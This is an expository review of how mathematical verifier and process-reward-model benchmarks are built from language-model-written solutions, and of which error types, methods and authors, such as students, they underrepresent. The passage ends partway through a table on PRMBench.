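# Mathematical benchmarks built from solutions written by language models: which errors and methods they miss

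## How solutions written by language models become test data

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can write a step-by-step solution to a mathematical problem, and the model that does so is called the *generator*. A *verifier* is any model that judges whether a solution, or a step of it, is correct. A *process reward model* (PRM) is a verifier trained to score each step. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) define a verifier as a function that takes a problem and the steps so far and returns "yes" if the latest step follows legitimately and "no" if it does not. Running the function after each step checks the whole solution, and the first "no" marks the first faulty step.

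Developers use verifiers to pick one answer out of many. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, sampled many solutions to each problem, kept the one their PRM scored highest, and warned that a system trained or steered in this way is only as reliable as the reward model. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, showed that if a generator keeps producing solutions until the verifier accepts one, the accuracy of the accepted solutions approaches the verifier's precision, meaning the share of accepted solutions that are right. Verifiers also grade proofs. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a test of research ability in theoretical computer science, uses a cheap model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, to judge each proof four times and counts the proof as correct if at least three verdicts are favourable, because expert checking would be too slow and expensive.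 Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, describe checking AI-written proofs as a growing bottleneck.

Verifiers make mistakes, so researchers test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of solutions whose correctness is already known. A benchmark needs both right and wrong solutions, because with only one kind, a verifier could score 100% by giving the same verdict every time. Right solutions are easy to find in textbooks and competition archives, but language models usually write the wrong ones.

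### From a problem to a labelled solution

Benchmark builders first choose problems, mostly from public collections with known answers. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a well-documented example of the whole procedure with 3,400 solutions, used four such collections, from grade-school arithmetic to Olympiad problems. Known answers make the later filtering easy, but requiring them tends to exclude "prove that" problems from the start, since a proof has no final answer to compare.

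The builders then sample solutions by running a generator that picks each next word at random, weighted by probability. Zheng and colleagues ran twelve open Qwen and Llama models at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the likeliest words even more likely, and a top-p of 0.9, which excludes the least likely words at each step. Both settings make rare continuations less frequent, so the samples presumably miss some rare errors.

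Benchmarks built from model-written solutions can also miss whole methods. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models reprove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* and compared the citations in each proof using Jaccard similarity, the number of citations that two proofs share divided by the number that appear in either. Three runs of Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 0.68 with one another and about 0.37 with the human proofs. Roughly 40% of the models' citations were to definitions, postulates and common notions, against 13% in the human text. Much of the difference between the models' proofs and the human ones is in the level of detail, and only about 27% of the Opus proofs took a truly different route. The human proofs also all come from one text, Heath's English translation, so the comparison doesn't show how much human provers differ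 among themselves. Still, a benchmark builder who samples the same model three times gets rather similar proofs.

After sampling solutions, the builders compare each final answer with the known one and keep a balanced set, often half right and half wrong. For the two hardest collections, Zheng and colleagues left out the weakest models, so that part of the test lacks any errors peculiar to them. A benchmark that relied only on filtering by final answer would also count faulty reasoning as correct whenever the answer was right. Among solutions with a right final answer, experts later found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an Olympiad-level collection.

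Next, the builders split each solution into steps. Models place paragraph breaks inconsistently, so Zheng and colleagues removed the line breaks and had another model insert new ones. That model altered the content in under 0.5% of cases, and the researchers discarded solutions whose final answer had changed. Once a solution is split, annotators can mark a miscalculation at the step where it occurs, but a forgotten case doesn't appear in any step, so they have to assign it to a neighbouring one.

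Labelling the steps takes the most work. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of harder problems, took more than 500 hours of human work. For ProcessBench, at least three people with doctoral-level expertise read each solution and marked the earliest wrong step. They hesitated when they were unsure how to solve the problem, so the builders gave them a *reference solution*, a solution known to be correct. This made the work easier but may count against solutions that use another method. Annotators also miss errors. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of reasoning about images, both human readers and models found missing premises harder to spot than inconsistencies or fabrications. If annotators miss an error, the benchmark lists a wrong solution as right and penalises a verifier that catches the error.

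A formal checker can replace the annotators, with some loss of accuracy. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had a model write every step both in prose and in the language of Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and labelled each prose step by whether its formal version passed. Claude Opus 5 audited 47 proofs labelled as wrong and found no error in 20 of them. Most of the mislabelling came from failures in the formal code rather than the mathematics. The team then removed the attempts they had classified as failing for that reason, but some sound steps with wrong labels remained.

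Finally, the builders discard solutions that annotators dispute. Zheng and colleagues added annotators until three agreed, up to a maximum of five, and discarded about 30% of the solutions. Among the Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators had agreed on 80.1% of the right ones but only 47.8% of the wrong ones. They therefore probably discarded wrong solutions to hard problems most often, and these are the cases where a verifier is most likely to struggle. Even better annotators might not agree on all of these. In Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues' *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, mathematicians who graded the same answer on a scale from 0 to 3 gave identical scores in 56.2% of cases.

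### First-error location and the F1 score

The labels support a task called *first-error location*, which means identifying the earliest wrong step or reporting that there is none. The task stops at the first error because it is unclear whether later steps should count as correct. If a solution finds x = 2 when the right value is 3, the algebra that follows may be valid and still produce a wrong answer.

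Let *a* be the verifier's accuracy on wrong solutions, where it must name the exact step, and *b* its accuracy on right solutions, where it must report no error. The *F1 score* for this task is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two ingredients. On the grade-school part of ProcessBench, the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct passed 100% of the right solutions and located the error in 15.5% of the wrong ones. Its F1 is 2 × 15.5 × 100 / 115.5, or 26.8, while an ordinary average would have given it a flattering 57.8. (In most of machine learning, F1 combines precision and recall instead, so the two kinds of score are not comparable.)

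### Errors by people, sampled errors and inserted errors

People are one of three sources of wrong solutions. Students make mistakes in homework and examinations, and Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, note that minor and major mistakes are common in the published literature. Somebody has to find and transcribe these solutions before an expert can label them.

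A *sampled error* is one that a model made while trying to solve the problem. To collect only such errors, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues always asked the model to prove the theorem, never told it to make a mistake, and withheld the proof checker's output so that the model could not repair its errors.

An *inserted error* is one that a person or, more often, a language model deliberately adds to a correct solution. In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions to include errors of chosen types, and people checked a tenth of the results. Insertion lets a benchmark's builders cover every type evenly, but the mix of errors then reflects the procedure that made them, as *Mycelium* (2026) points out for tests of factual fabrication.

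Results from neighbouring fields suggest that inserted errors are often easier to catch than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve models reviewing code for hardware designs missed 28 of 504 real bugs written by models, but only 9 of 504 bugs inserted into the same designs. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), AI systems that review scientific papers did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions inserted by a model. The difficulty also depends on which model inserts the errors. In *FLAWS* (2025), errors from GPT-5 were generally harder to identify than errors from Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), inserted errors covered nearly all the mistakes that a model made by itself on multiplication, though there are fewer ways to go wrong in multiplication than in a proof.

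Sampling avoids the artificial errors of insertion and costs far less than collecting errors from people, since a generator can produce thousands of attempts for the price of the computing. The attempts also resemble what a verifier will check in use, which is mostly model output. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) goes further and argues that only the errors of the generator a verifier is paired with make a fair test, because the verifier may be excellent on random errors and poor on that generator's. This is a good argument for a company that knows which generator it will use, but a weaker one for a public benchmark, whose users will check solutions from newer models and sometimes from people.

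Errors made by people could add to those made by models, because the two only partly overlap. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, compared models with students on 3,202 multiple-choice questions in six subjects. When a model answered wrongly, it chose the students' most common wrong option between about half and 59% of the time. Guessing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Even when a model and a student choose the same wrong answer, their reasoning may differ. Models also make errors that experts are unlikely to make. Graders for *IMProofBench* found fundamental misunderstandings in 10% of model solutions, including some that would be unlikely in any professional mathematician in the area. Klowden and Tao give the example of an AI-written argument that looks flawless but asserts that all odd numbers are prime.

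### What a recall figure averages over

A verifier's *recall* is the share of wrong solutions that it rejects. Call the recall on solutions by author *a* r_a, where an author may be a model or a group of people, and let w_a be the share of the test's wrong solutions that this author wrote. The recall that the benchmark measures is then

R = Σ w_a × r_a

with the sum running over all authors and the weights adding up to 1.

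Suppose a verifier catches 90% of model A's errors, 70% of model B's and 50% of people's. Its recall R is 90% on a test drawn only from model A, but 0.2 × 90 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.5 × 50 = 64% on a test where 20% of the errors come from A, 30% from B and 50% from people. If people wrote none of the test, their errors have zero weight, so the published figure would be the same whether the verifier caught 50% or 5% of them.

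Real differences between the models that write solutions can be larger than invented ones. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had fifteen models judge one another's solutions to a total of 2,347 mathematical problems. To compare generators fairly, they measured recall only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. As a verifier, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Nearly all the verifiers likewise rejected a smaller share of the stronger generators' wrong solutions. A test with equal numbers of wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B would report 42.5% for Qwen2.5-72B and hide this difference. Weak generators tended to contradict themselves in obvious ways, while strong ones carried an early mistake consistently through a well-organised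 argument.

Lu and colleagues studied 37 models and found that verification helped less the more alike the generator and verifier were. *Verification Mirage* (2026) examines the extreme case, in which a model checks its own answers. Six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images. Even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how deceptive each generator's errors were, all six accepted their own errors more readily than those of other models. A set of sampled solutions may therefore be an unusually hard test for one verifier but an ordinary one for another.

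A larger test helps only with errors that the generator makes. If each solution independently contains a given error with probability *p*, a test of *n* solutions has no example of it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an error that occurs in 1 in 1,000 solutions, that probability is 82% in a test of 200 solutions and 3% in a test of 3,400. Even the larger test would contain only three or four examples on average, too few to estimate recall on that error.

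The Euclid proofs show the same thing on a small scale. Across their three Opus runs, Li and colleagues confirmed errors in 26 of 1,395 proofs, spread over 22 propositions. No proposition had errors in all three runs, and each run alone revealed errors in only seven to ten of the 22. Further runs would presumably reveal more. But if the generator never makes a particular error, *p* is zero and the formula gives a 100% chance that the error is missing from the test, however large the test is. Such an error can enter the test only through another author.

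## PRM800K and VtG: "student" errors written by language models

PRM800K and VtG are two early datasets that mark the first error in each wrong solution. Each takes its wrong solutions from a single language model, but later researchers have often described both as students' work. It therefore matters where the solutions came from, how the builders chose them, and how closely the errors resemble students' errors.

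### Convincing wrong answers in PRM800K

In 2023 OpenAI released PRM800K, the labelled solutions it had used to train its best PRM. The problems come from MATH, a public collection of competition problems. Lightman and colleagues generated all the solutions with one version of GPT-4, which they had trained further on mathematical text and then on correct solutions written with one step per line. People labelled each step as positive, negative or neutral. They used neutral for ambiguous steps, such as a valid move that leads nowhere. The training set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one method.

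In the first phase of PRM800K, which supplied about 5% of the labels, labellers compared several possible next steps and could write their own if all were wrong. People therefore wrote a few of the steps in the dataset, though presumably not the faulty ones. In the second phase, the generator wrote whole solutions and labellers stopped at the first step they marked negative.

To choose which of these solutions to show the labellers, Lightman and colleagues scored many solutions to each problem with their latest PRM and picked out those with a high score but a wrong final answer, which they called "convincing". They did this in ten rounds and retrained the PRM between rounds. They reasoned that a PRM learns little from errors it already catches, whereas a convincing wrong answer must contain at least one step that it has misjudged. In a smaller experiment, with a large PRM standing in for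 the human labellers, training on a random sample needed about 2.6 times as much data as training on mostly convincing wrong answers.

This selection changes which errors the dataset contains. The PRM scores a solution by multiplying together the probabilities it gives to each step being correct, so a single step rated at 0.1 limits the solution's score to 0.1 or less. A solution with a blatant mistake therefore falls to the bottom of the ranking. For example, if 80% of the generator's wrong solutions contain an obvious slip and 20% a subtle error, and the PRM misses 5% of the obvious slips and half of the subtle errors, then out of every 100 wrong solutions, 4 with an obvious slip and 10 with a subtle error would be selected. Subtle errors would make up 71% of the selected wrong solutions, compared with 20% of all the wrong solutions generated.

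The frequency of an error in PRM800K is thus a poor guide to how often GPT-4 made it, let alone how often a student would. It also depends on which errors a PRM built from GPT-4 failed to detect, so the selected errors may be unusually hard for verifiers of the same family. Faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer is scarce too, since only 13.2% of the second-phase solutions reached the right answer, against 85.1% in the first phase. These properties are acceptable in training data, which is what Lightman and colleagues wanted, but they become a problem when someone uses the same solutions to estimate how well a verifier handles ordinary mistakes.

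### Who wrote the attempts in VtG

VtG, short for "verify then generate", came out of research on automated tutors. In *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024) wanted one model to find a student's mistake before another wrote the tutor's reply. They hired teachers to mark the first wrong step in 1,002 incorrect attempts at grade-school word problems, using a reference solution. A second annotator marked a tenth of the sample, and the two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). To balance the wrong attempts with right ones, the team had a model rephrase reference solutions as a student might write them.

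The wrong attempts come from *MathDial* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2023), an earlier dataset of tutoring conversations. GPT-3.5 wrote them while trying to solve the problems. The abstract's phrase "prompted to represent common student errors" sounds as though the model made mistakes on purpose, but the prompt contained two worked examples with correct solutions and nothing about students or mistakes. The researchers ran the model 50 times on each problem, grouped the wrong attempts by final answer, and kept one from the largest group.

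A second model, InstructGPT, then played a student. It received the wrong attempt and a short profile, for example of someone who has trouble telling relevant information from irrelevant, and discussed the attempt with a human teacher. VtG uses the attempts from before the conversation, so its errors were sampled from GPT-3.5 and not produced by the role-play.

Macina and colleagues also filtered the attempts heavily. GPT-3.5 got 2,313 of the 5,684 original problems wrong at least once, and 1,131 problems remained after filtering. They used a calculator to find and remove simple arithmetic slips, which they considered uninteresting for teaching, and dropped answers within 0.1 of the right one because rounding errors are more typical of models than of people. They removed attempts shorter than 300 characters or longer than 500, which would exclude a student's three-line answer. They also removed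 problems on which at least 49 of the 50 attempts gave the same wrong answer. Some of those problems may have had incorrect answer keys, but this rule would also exclude any error that GPT-3.5 made almost every time.

Teachers classed about 80% of the mistakes in the resulting set as conceptual. The remaining fifth were arithmetic errors, despite the calculator. The teachers also judged most of the mistakes to be typical of a sixth-grader (about eleven or twelve years old). This is decent evidence that the individual errors are plausible, but not that the set covers the errors students make, because the teachers could rate only the mistakes GPT-3.5 made. Macina and colleagues acknowledge that some kinds of confusion may be over- or under-represented. Daheim and colleagues add that real students may skip steps or use notation loosely, and explain that they used model-written solutions because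 student data is sensitive.

### How the attempts became "student solutions"

Papers that reuse these datasets have not always repeated these caveats. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested six models on both datasets, mainly to see whether a reference solution helps. They describe VtG as "incorrect stepwise student attempts" and PRM800K as "incorrect stepwise student solutions". The accuracies below are for naming the first wrong step without a reference solution.

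| Verifier | VtG | PRM800K |
|---|---|---|
| Random step | 18.3% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9% | 24.1% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 39.3% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9% | 42.5% |

These verifiers date from 2024, and current ones may do much better. The figures describe only how well the verifiers located errors by GPT-3.5 and by a relative of GPT-4. They also can't show which generator makes errors that are harder to find, because the PRM800K problems are more advanced than the grade-school ones and their solutions are longer, with an average of 13.3 steps compared with 5.9.

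In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) mention that GPT-3.5 generated the MathDial examples but still call the final answers the student's "actual incorrect answer". They trained a small Llama model to continue a flawed solution to its wrong conclusion. It reached the same final answer as GPT-3.5 in 70.2% of cases, a figure they call the student-match rate. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) similarly lists PRM800K among sources of detailed signals about student errors. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) is more careful, calling MathDial "half-authentic" because only the teachers were real.

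Students wrote none of the wrong solutions in either set, so their weight in the recall formula is zero. A reader who takes the "student" label literally will assume it is 100%.

### Do models and students choose the same wrong answers?

The mislabelling would do less harm if models made the same mistakes as students. The best direct evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, where researchers can compare a model's wrong choice with those of many students. Liu and colleagues collected 3,202 questions, 807 of them in mathematics. Each question had four options and answers from at least 50 students, more than 5% of whom got it wrong. They tested Qwen and Llama models ranging in size from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

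Liu and colleagues first compared the probability a model gave to each wrong option with the share of students who chose it, using two formats. In the letter format, the model saw the question with all four options, and they read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. In the wording format, it saw only the question, and they calculated how likely it was to produce the text of each option. The correlations in the letter format were 0.34 for the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, 0.37 for 14 billion and 0.35 for 72 billion. For the Llama models, they were 0.28 at 8 billion and 0.30 at 70 billion. In the wording format, all five correlations were lower, between 0.13 and 0.18.

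The second analysis measured how often a model's wrong answer was also the students' most common wrong option, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

| Model | Wrong answers (letter) | Matched students | Wrong answers (wording) | Matched students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 1,781 | 51.6% | 2,116 | 39.0% |
| Llama 1B | 1,887 | 49.2% | 2,079 | 38.7% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1,309 | 54.2% | 1,886 | 41.5% |
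| Llama 3B | 1,515 | 51.2% | 1,893 | 42.0% |
| Qwen 3B | 1,078 | 55.9% | 1,758 | 41.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 794 | 56.5% | 1,630 | 41.3% |
| Llama 8B | 1,259 | 51.4% | 1,684 | 43.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 561 | 58.6% | 1,451 | 42.9% |
| Llama 70B | 747 | 54.2% | 1,352 | 43.7% |
| Qwen 72B | 435 | 59.3% | 1,323 | 42.6% |

The format makes more difference than the size of the model. Liu and colleagues suggest that the letter format is closer to how students take such a test, because students compare the options. But a generator writing a solution for a benchmark has no options to compare, so the wording figures, which are not far above chance, are arguably more relevant here. The slight rise with size is hard to interpret, because the largest Qwen model made 435 errors in the letter format and the smallest made 1,781. The questions that a large model still gets wrong may simply be ones with an especially tempting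 wrong option. Mathematics supplied only a quarter of the questions, and its results are not reported separately.

*Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparison in mathematics alone, using simulated students instead of sampled errors. Ten open models answered 631 multiple-choice questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a representative test of American students, in the role of fourth-, eighth- and twelfth-graders of different abilities. The simulated classes were good at predicting which questions students would find hard. With the three best models combined, the correlation with the real share of correct answers was between 0.75 and 0.82, depending on the grade. They were much worse at predicting which wrong answers students would choose. The most common wrong option among simulated students matched the most common among real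 students for only about 31% to 47% of questions, depending on the model. Random choice among the wrong options would match for 33% of four-option questions and 25% of five-option ones, so the weakest models did little better than guessing. The matches were poorest in algebra.

Newer models may be worse at this kind of imitation. Ikram and colleagues gave models the flawed GPT-3.5 solutions with the final answer removed and told them to continue without correcting anything. Without worked examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the original wrong answer 21.6% of the time and the right one 70.4% of the time. A much smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, reached the original wrong answer about half the time. Better prompting or training might make the imitation better, but simply asking a strong model to make a child's mistakes does not reliably produce them. Problem difficulty also matters,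 at least in programming. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), the simulated errors were more varied on tasks that students struggled with, but less like the students' own.

Multiple-choice data also leaves out most of what a verifier has to judge. The test's author chooses the wrong options in advance, so a mistake that leads to any other answer can't appear. A student may guess, or reach the right option by bad reasoning. Different mistakes can also produce the same wrong answer. A student who answers 14 to 3 + 4 × 2 may believe in always working from left to right, or may know the rule but have imagined brackets around 3 + 4. Ikram and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 invent several explanations for each wrong answer in MathDial, then used other models to remove the implausible and repetitive ones. Of the 1,848 questions that still had any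 explanations, 52.6% had at least two distinct ones. Since models both wrote and judged the explanations, the percentage is little evidence about real classrooms, but it does show that a final answer only loosely constrains the reasoning behind it.

At school level, the wrong answers of models and students overlap modestly more than they would by chance. Nobody can estimate a verifier's recall on students' written solutions from this overlap, because the same wrong answer can come from different steps.

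### Verifiers on students' handwritten work

That requires students' actual work. *DrawEduMath* (2025) is a benchmark of 2,030 images of handwritten or hand-drawn responses by American school students. Teachers described the images and answered questions about them. *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (Lucy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how eleven models released in 2025 did on the benchmark. The models had to answer questions about what the student had written or drawn in each image and about whether it was right.

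All eleven models did worse on work that contained an error. Even when the researchers compared responses to the same problem, the models' accuracy in describing the content was 6 to 10 percentage points lower for flawed work. Messier handwriting doesn't explain the gap. One of the researchers redrew 336 of the responses neatly on a digital canvas, and the four models they retested still showed a gap of 4 to 10 points.

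Models seem to misdescribe flawed work partly because they are biased toward describing correct work. In one example, a student had drawn 12 squares where the right number was 9, and a model reported 9. Among the wrong descriptions of flawed work that Lucy and colleagues could compare with correct solutions, between 29% and 35% matched what students with correct solutions had usually drawn. A verifier with this bias would miss errors because it misread the work, even if its mathematical judgement were sound.

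Questions about correctness were the hardest type for every model. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether the student had put the decimal point in the right place, some models scored close to the 50% that guessing would give. Some tended to report errors that weren't there and others tended to overlook real ones, and models from the same developer didn't consistently lean the same way. A teacher's written description of the image helped, but even with it the models did worse on correctness questions than they did on other types without it, so reading the image is only part of the difficulty.

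Comparing these results with GPT-4o's 54.5% on VtG can't show whether real students' errors are harder to catch, because the tasks are too different. DrawEduMath uses images and does not ask for the first wrong step. The weakness on flawed work is also not limited to students' errors. When Daheim and colleagues asked models whether whole solutions were right or wrong, without a reference, Llama 3 70B had an F1 score (here the usual combination of precision and recall) of 0.74 for right solutions and 0.58 for wrong ones. Lucy and colleagues cite this as an earlier finding about "erroneous student math", although GPT-3.5 had written the wrong solutions.

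A fair comparison would test the same verifier on typed solutions to the same problems by students and by a generator, with teachers marking the first error in each solution. None of these studies does this. The privacy concerns that led Daheim and colleagues to use model-written solutions would make such a comparison awkward to arrange, and it would not show how well verifiers detect the errors of professional mathematicians. But a few hundred solutions from each source would be enough to reveal a large difference in recall, and this would require far less labelling than PRM800K did.

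## ProcessBench and PRMBench: errors sampled from models and errors inserted by one

PRM800K and VtG each contain the errors of a single model. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues used twelve models to generate solutions so that the solutions would vary more in style. A month later, Song and colleagues released PRMBench, which uses inserted errors instead. Developers of new PRMs now often report scores on both benchmarks, as in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026).

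### Twelve generators from two families

The twelve generators are eight Qwen models from Alibaba and four Llama models from Meta. According to the published counts, Qwen models wrote 2,334 of the 3,400 solutions (69%) and Llama models wrote the other 1,066. Qwen models also wrote 67% of the 2,221 wrong solutions. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote one in six of the wrong solutions.

| Problem set | Generators | Wrong solutions by Qwen | Wrong solutions by Llama | Right answers with a wrong step |
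|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 12 | 135 | 72 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 10 | 360 | 234 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 8 | 460 | 201 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad) | 8 | 525 | 234 | 51.8% |

Zheng and colleagues left the weakest models out of the two hardest sets. A bug in their code also left solutions by Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B out of the MATH set, so that set lacks errors from two of the strongest generators.

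In the recall formula, Qwen's errors have a weight of about two-thirds, Llama's about a third, and other models' zero. These weights don't carry over exactly to the headline score, which is the plain average of four F1 scores, one for each problem set. In that average, a wrong solution from GSM8K counts nearly four times as much as one from Omni-MATH.

Zheng and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to write 254 of the solutions, divide every solution into steps, and compare the final answers with the known ones. They also tested it as a verifier. The way it divided the solutions may favor Qwen verifiers, though nothing in the results shows that it does. If it marked a correct final answer as wrong, annotators would usually have found no error in the solution, and Zheng and colleagues discarded such conflicts (under 1% of cases).

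Two model families may be too few. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used fifteen generators from eight families for *LSR-Ben*, a benchmark of errors in science and logic, because they expected different models to reason differently. To check, they fed solutions by different models into Qwen3-8B, took its internal representation of the last token of each solution, and plotted the results in two dimensions. The distributions differed considerably between generators. This is weak evidence about errors, because the end of a solution is mostly the final answer and its formatting, and models can differ in formatting while making the same mistakes. The differences in recall that Zhou and colleagues measured between Llama and Qwen solutions are a better reason for concern.

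Zheng and colleagues name two limitations of ProcessBench: possible mistakes in the labels and the loss of hard problems when disputed solutions were discarded. They don't list the absence of human solutions or of other model families as a limitation. They describe their choice of generators as a source of diversity, and it is more diverse than PRM800K's single generator.

### Right answers reached by wrong steps

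The rates in the last column of the table were new evidence when ProcessBench appeared. They rose with difficulty for every generator, and no generator stood out as much worse than the others.

The percentages depend on what counts as an error. Zheng and colleagues told annotators to include missing conditions and missing justifications, so some of these solutions have gaps rather than false statements. A contestant's solution that guesses a pattern from small cases and gets the right number would also count as having a gap. Zheng and colleagues also chose solutions from a balance of strong and weak generators, so 51.8% isn't the error rate of any particular model, and newer models may do better.

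Of the 2,221 wrong solutions, 521 (nearly a quarter) end in the right answer, so grading by final answer alone would have marked them correct.

### Step labels estimated from continuations

The same problem affects one way of training PRMs. Human labels are expensive, so developers often estimate whether a step is right by having a model continue the solution from that step several times. In the strict version, a step counts as right if at least one continuation reaches the known answer. Math-Shepherd, an early open PRM, learned from labels of this kind.

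Zheng and colleagues gave two reasons to distrust these labels. First, the labels depend heavily on the model that writes the solutions, so a PRM trained on them would "naturally fail" on steps by other models. Second, a continuation can reach the right answer from a wrong step. Their results fit both objections. Math-Shepherd scored 31.5 on ProcessBench, and two later PRMs trained in roughly the same way scored 28.4 and 26.6. A PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5.

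These PRMs differ in too many ways to show which objection matters more. The same team came closer to an answer in a follow-up, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on labels from different sources and tested each version on ProcessBench.

| Source of the training labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
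|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Continuations, Qwen solutions | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| A model's judgement, same Qwen solutions | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The results suggest that solutions from unfamiliar models are not the main problem. Qwen models wrote the solutions and continuations used to train the PRM in the second row, as well as two-thirds of the test, but this PRM did not do well. The PRM in the last row did best, although it learned only from GPT-4's solutions, none of which are in ProcessBench. The PRMs in the second and third rows learned from the same solutions with different labels, and their results differ widely on the hard problems.

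On GSM8K, though, the continuation labels gave the best PRM of the four. This fits the second objection, since right answers from wrong steps are rare on easy problems and common on hard ones. Suppose each step gets eight independent continuations, as in the team's own data, and a model can finish a hard problem from a correct step only one time in ten. All eight then fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the correct step is labelled wrong. If the model also reaches the right answer from a wrong step one time in ten, the wrong step is labelled correct 57% of the time, as often as a correct step is, so the labels carry no information. Zhang and colleagues found that the PRM trained on Qwen continuations both rejected right solutions and missed errors more often than the PRM trained on a model's judgements. On Omni-MATH, it passed 54.4% of the right solutions and located the error in 12.1%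 of the wrong ones, compared with 95.4% and 22.3% for the other PRM.

So label noise probably explains more of the gap than a mismatch between authors. Later work also suggests this. *SCAN* (2025) describes a method for cleaning up continuation labels, and Sun and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained with it scored 64.7 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the one trained on PRM800K.

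The claim about authorship may still be partly true, and ProcessBench could help test it. Each entry records which model wrote the solution, so anyone who runs a PRM on the benchmark can compute its recall separately for Llama's errors and Qwen's. Zheng et al. and Zhang et al. broke their results down by problem set instead.

### ProcessBench scores in 2026

General language models have improved a lot on this test since 2024, when GPT-4o scored 61.9. When Sun and colleagues let them reason at length before answering, Gemini-3.8-flash scored 84.4, DeepSeek-v3.2 81.0 and GPT-5.5 80.1. The best PRM they tested, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3. Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 73.6, three points below a Qwen3 model eight times its size.

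All of these scores are below the 87.9 that Zheng and colleagues reported for o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. *GPRM* (2026) still includes that figure for comparison. It would be surprising if o1-mini were really better than GPT-5.5 at finding errors, and part of the difference may come from how the models were tested. For example, Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 when Zheng and colleagues took a majority vote over eight attempts, and 52.6 when Sun and colleagues averaged three runs. A gap of a few points between papers is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

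Newer models may also be stricter than the annotators. On LSR-Ben, GPT-5.5 named a step before the labelled one in 41.7% of wrong solutions when it answered without extended reasoning. Some of these are surely false alarms, but others could be real gaps that the annotators let pass, and the score counts both as failures. Annotators also often disagree about where an error occurs. In a pilot with 18 model-written solutions, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found that pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. ProcessBench reduces this problem by keeping only solutions on which three annotators agreed, but this favours errors that are easy to locate.

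A high score on ProcessBench also doesn't carry over to other collections of sampled errors. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B averaged 37.4 on LSR-Ben, less than half its ProcessBench score, while Gemini-3.8-flash fell only to 64.4. The change of subject is probably the main reason, since the Qwen model specialises in mathematics, but the generators also changed, and the two effects can't be separated.

### PRMBench: eight faults inserted by GPT-4o

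PRMBench has 6,216 cases with 83,456 labelled steps. For 6,051 of them, GPT-4o rewrote a correct solution from PRM800K to contain one of eight faults, with about 757 cases per fault. The remaining 165 are correct solutions written by QwQ, a Qwen reasoning model. They test whether verifiers accept more than one way to reach an answer.

| Inserted fault | People | Gemini 2.0 Thinking | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B |
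|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant steps | 80.2 | 68.5 | 50.4 |
| Circular reasoning | 81.7 | 63.8 | 58.8 |
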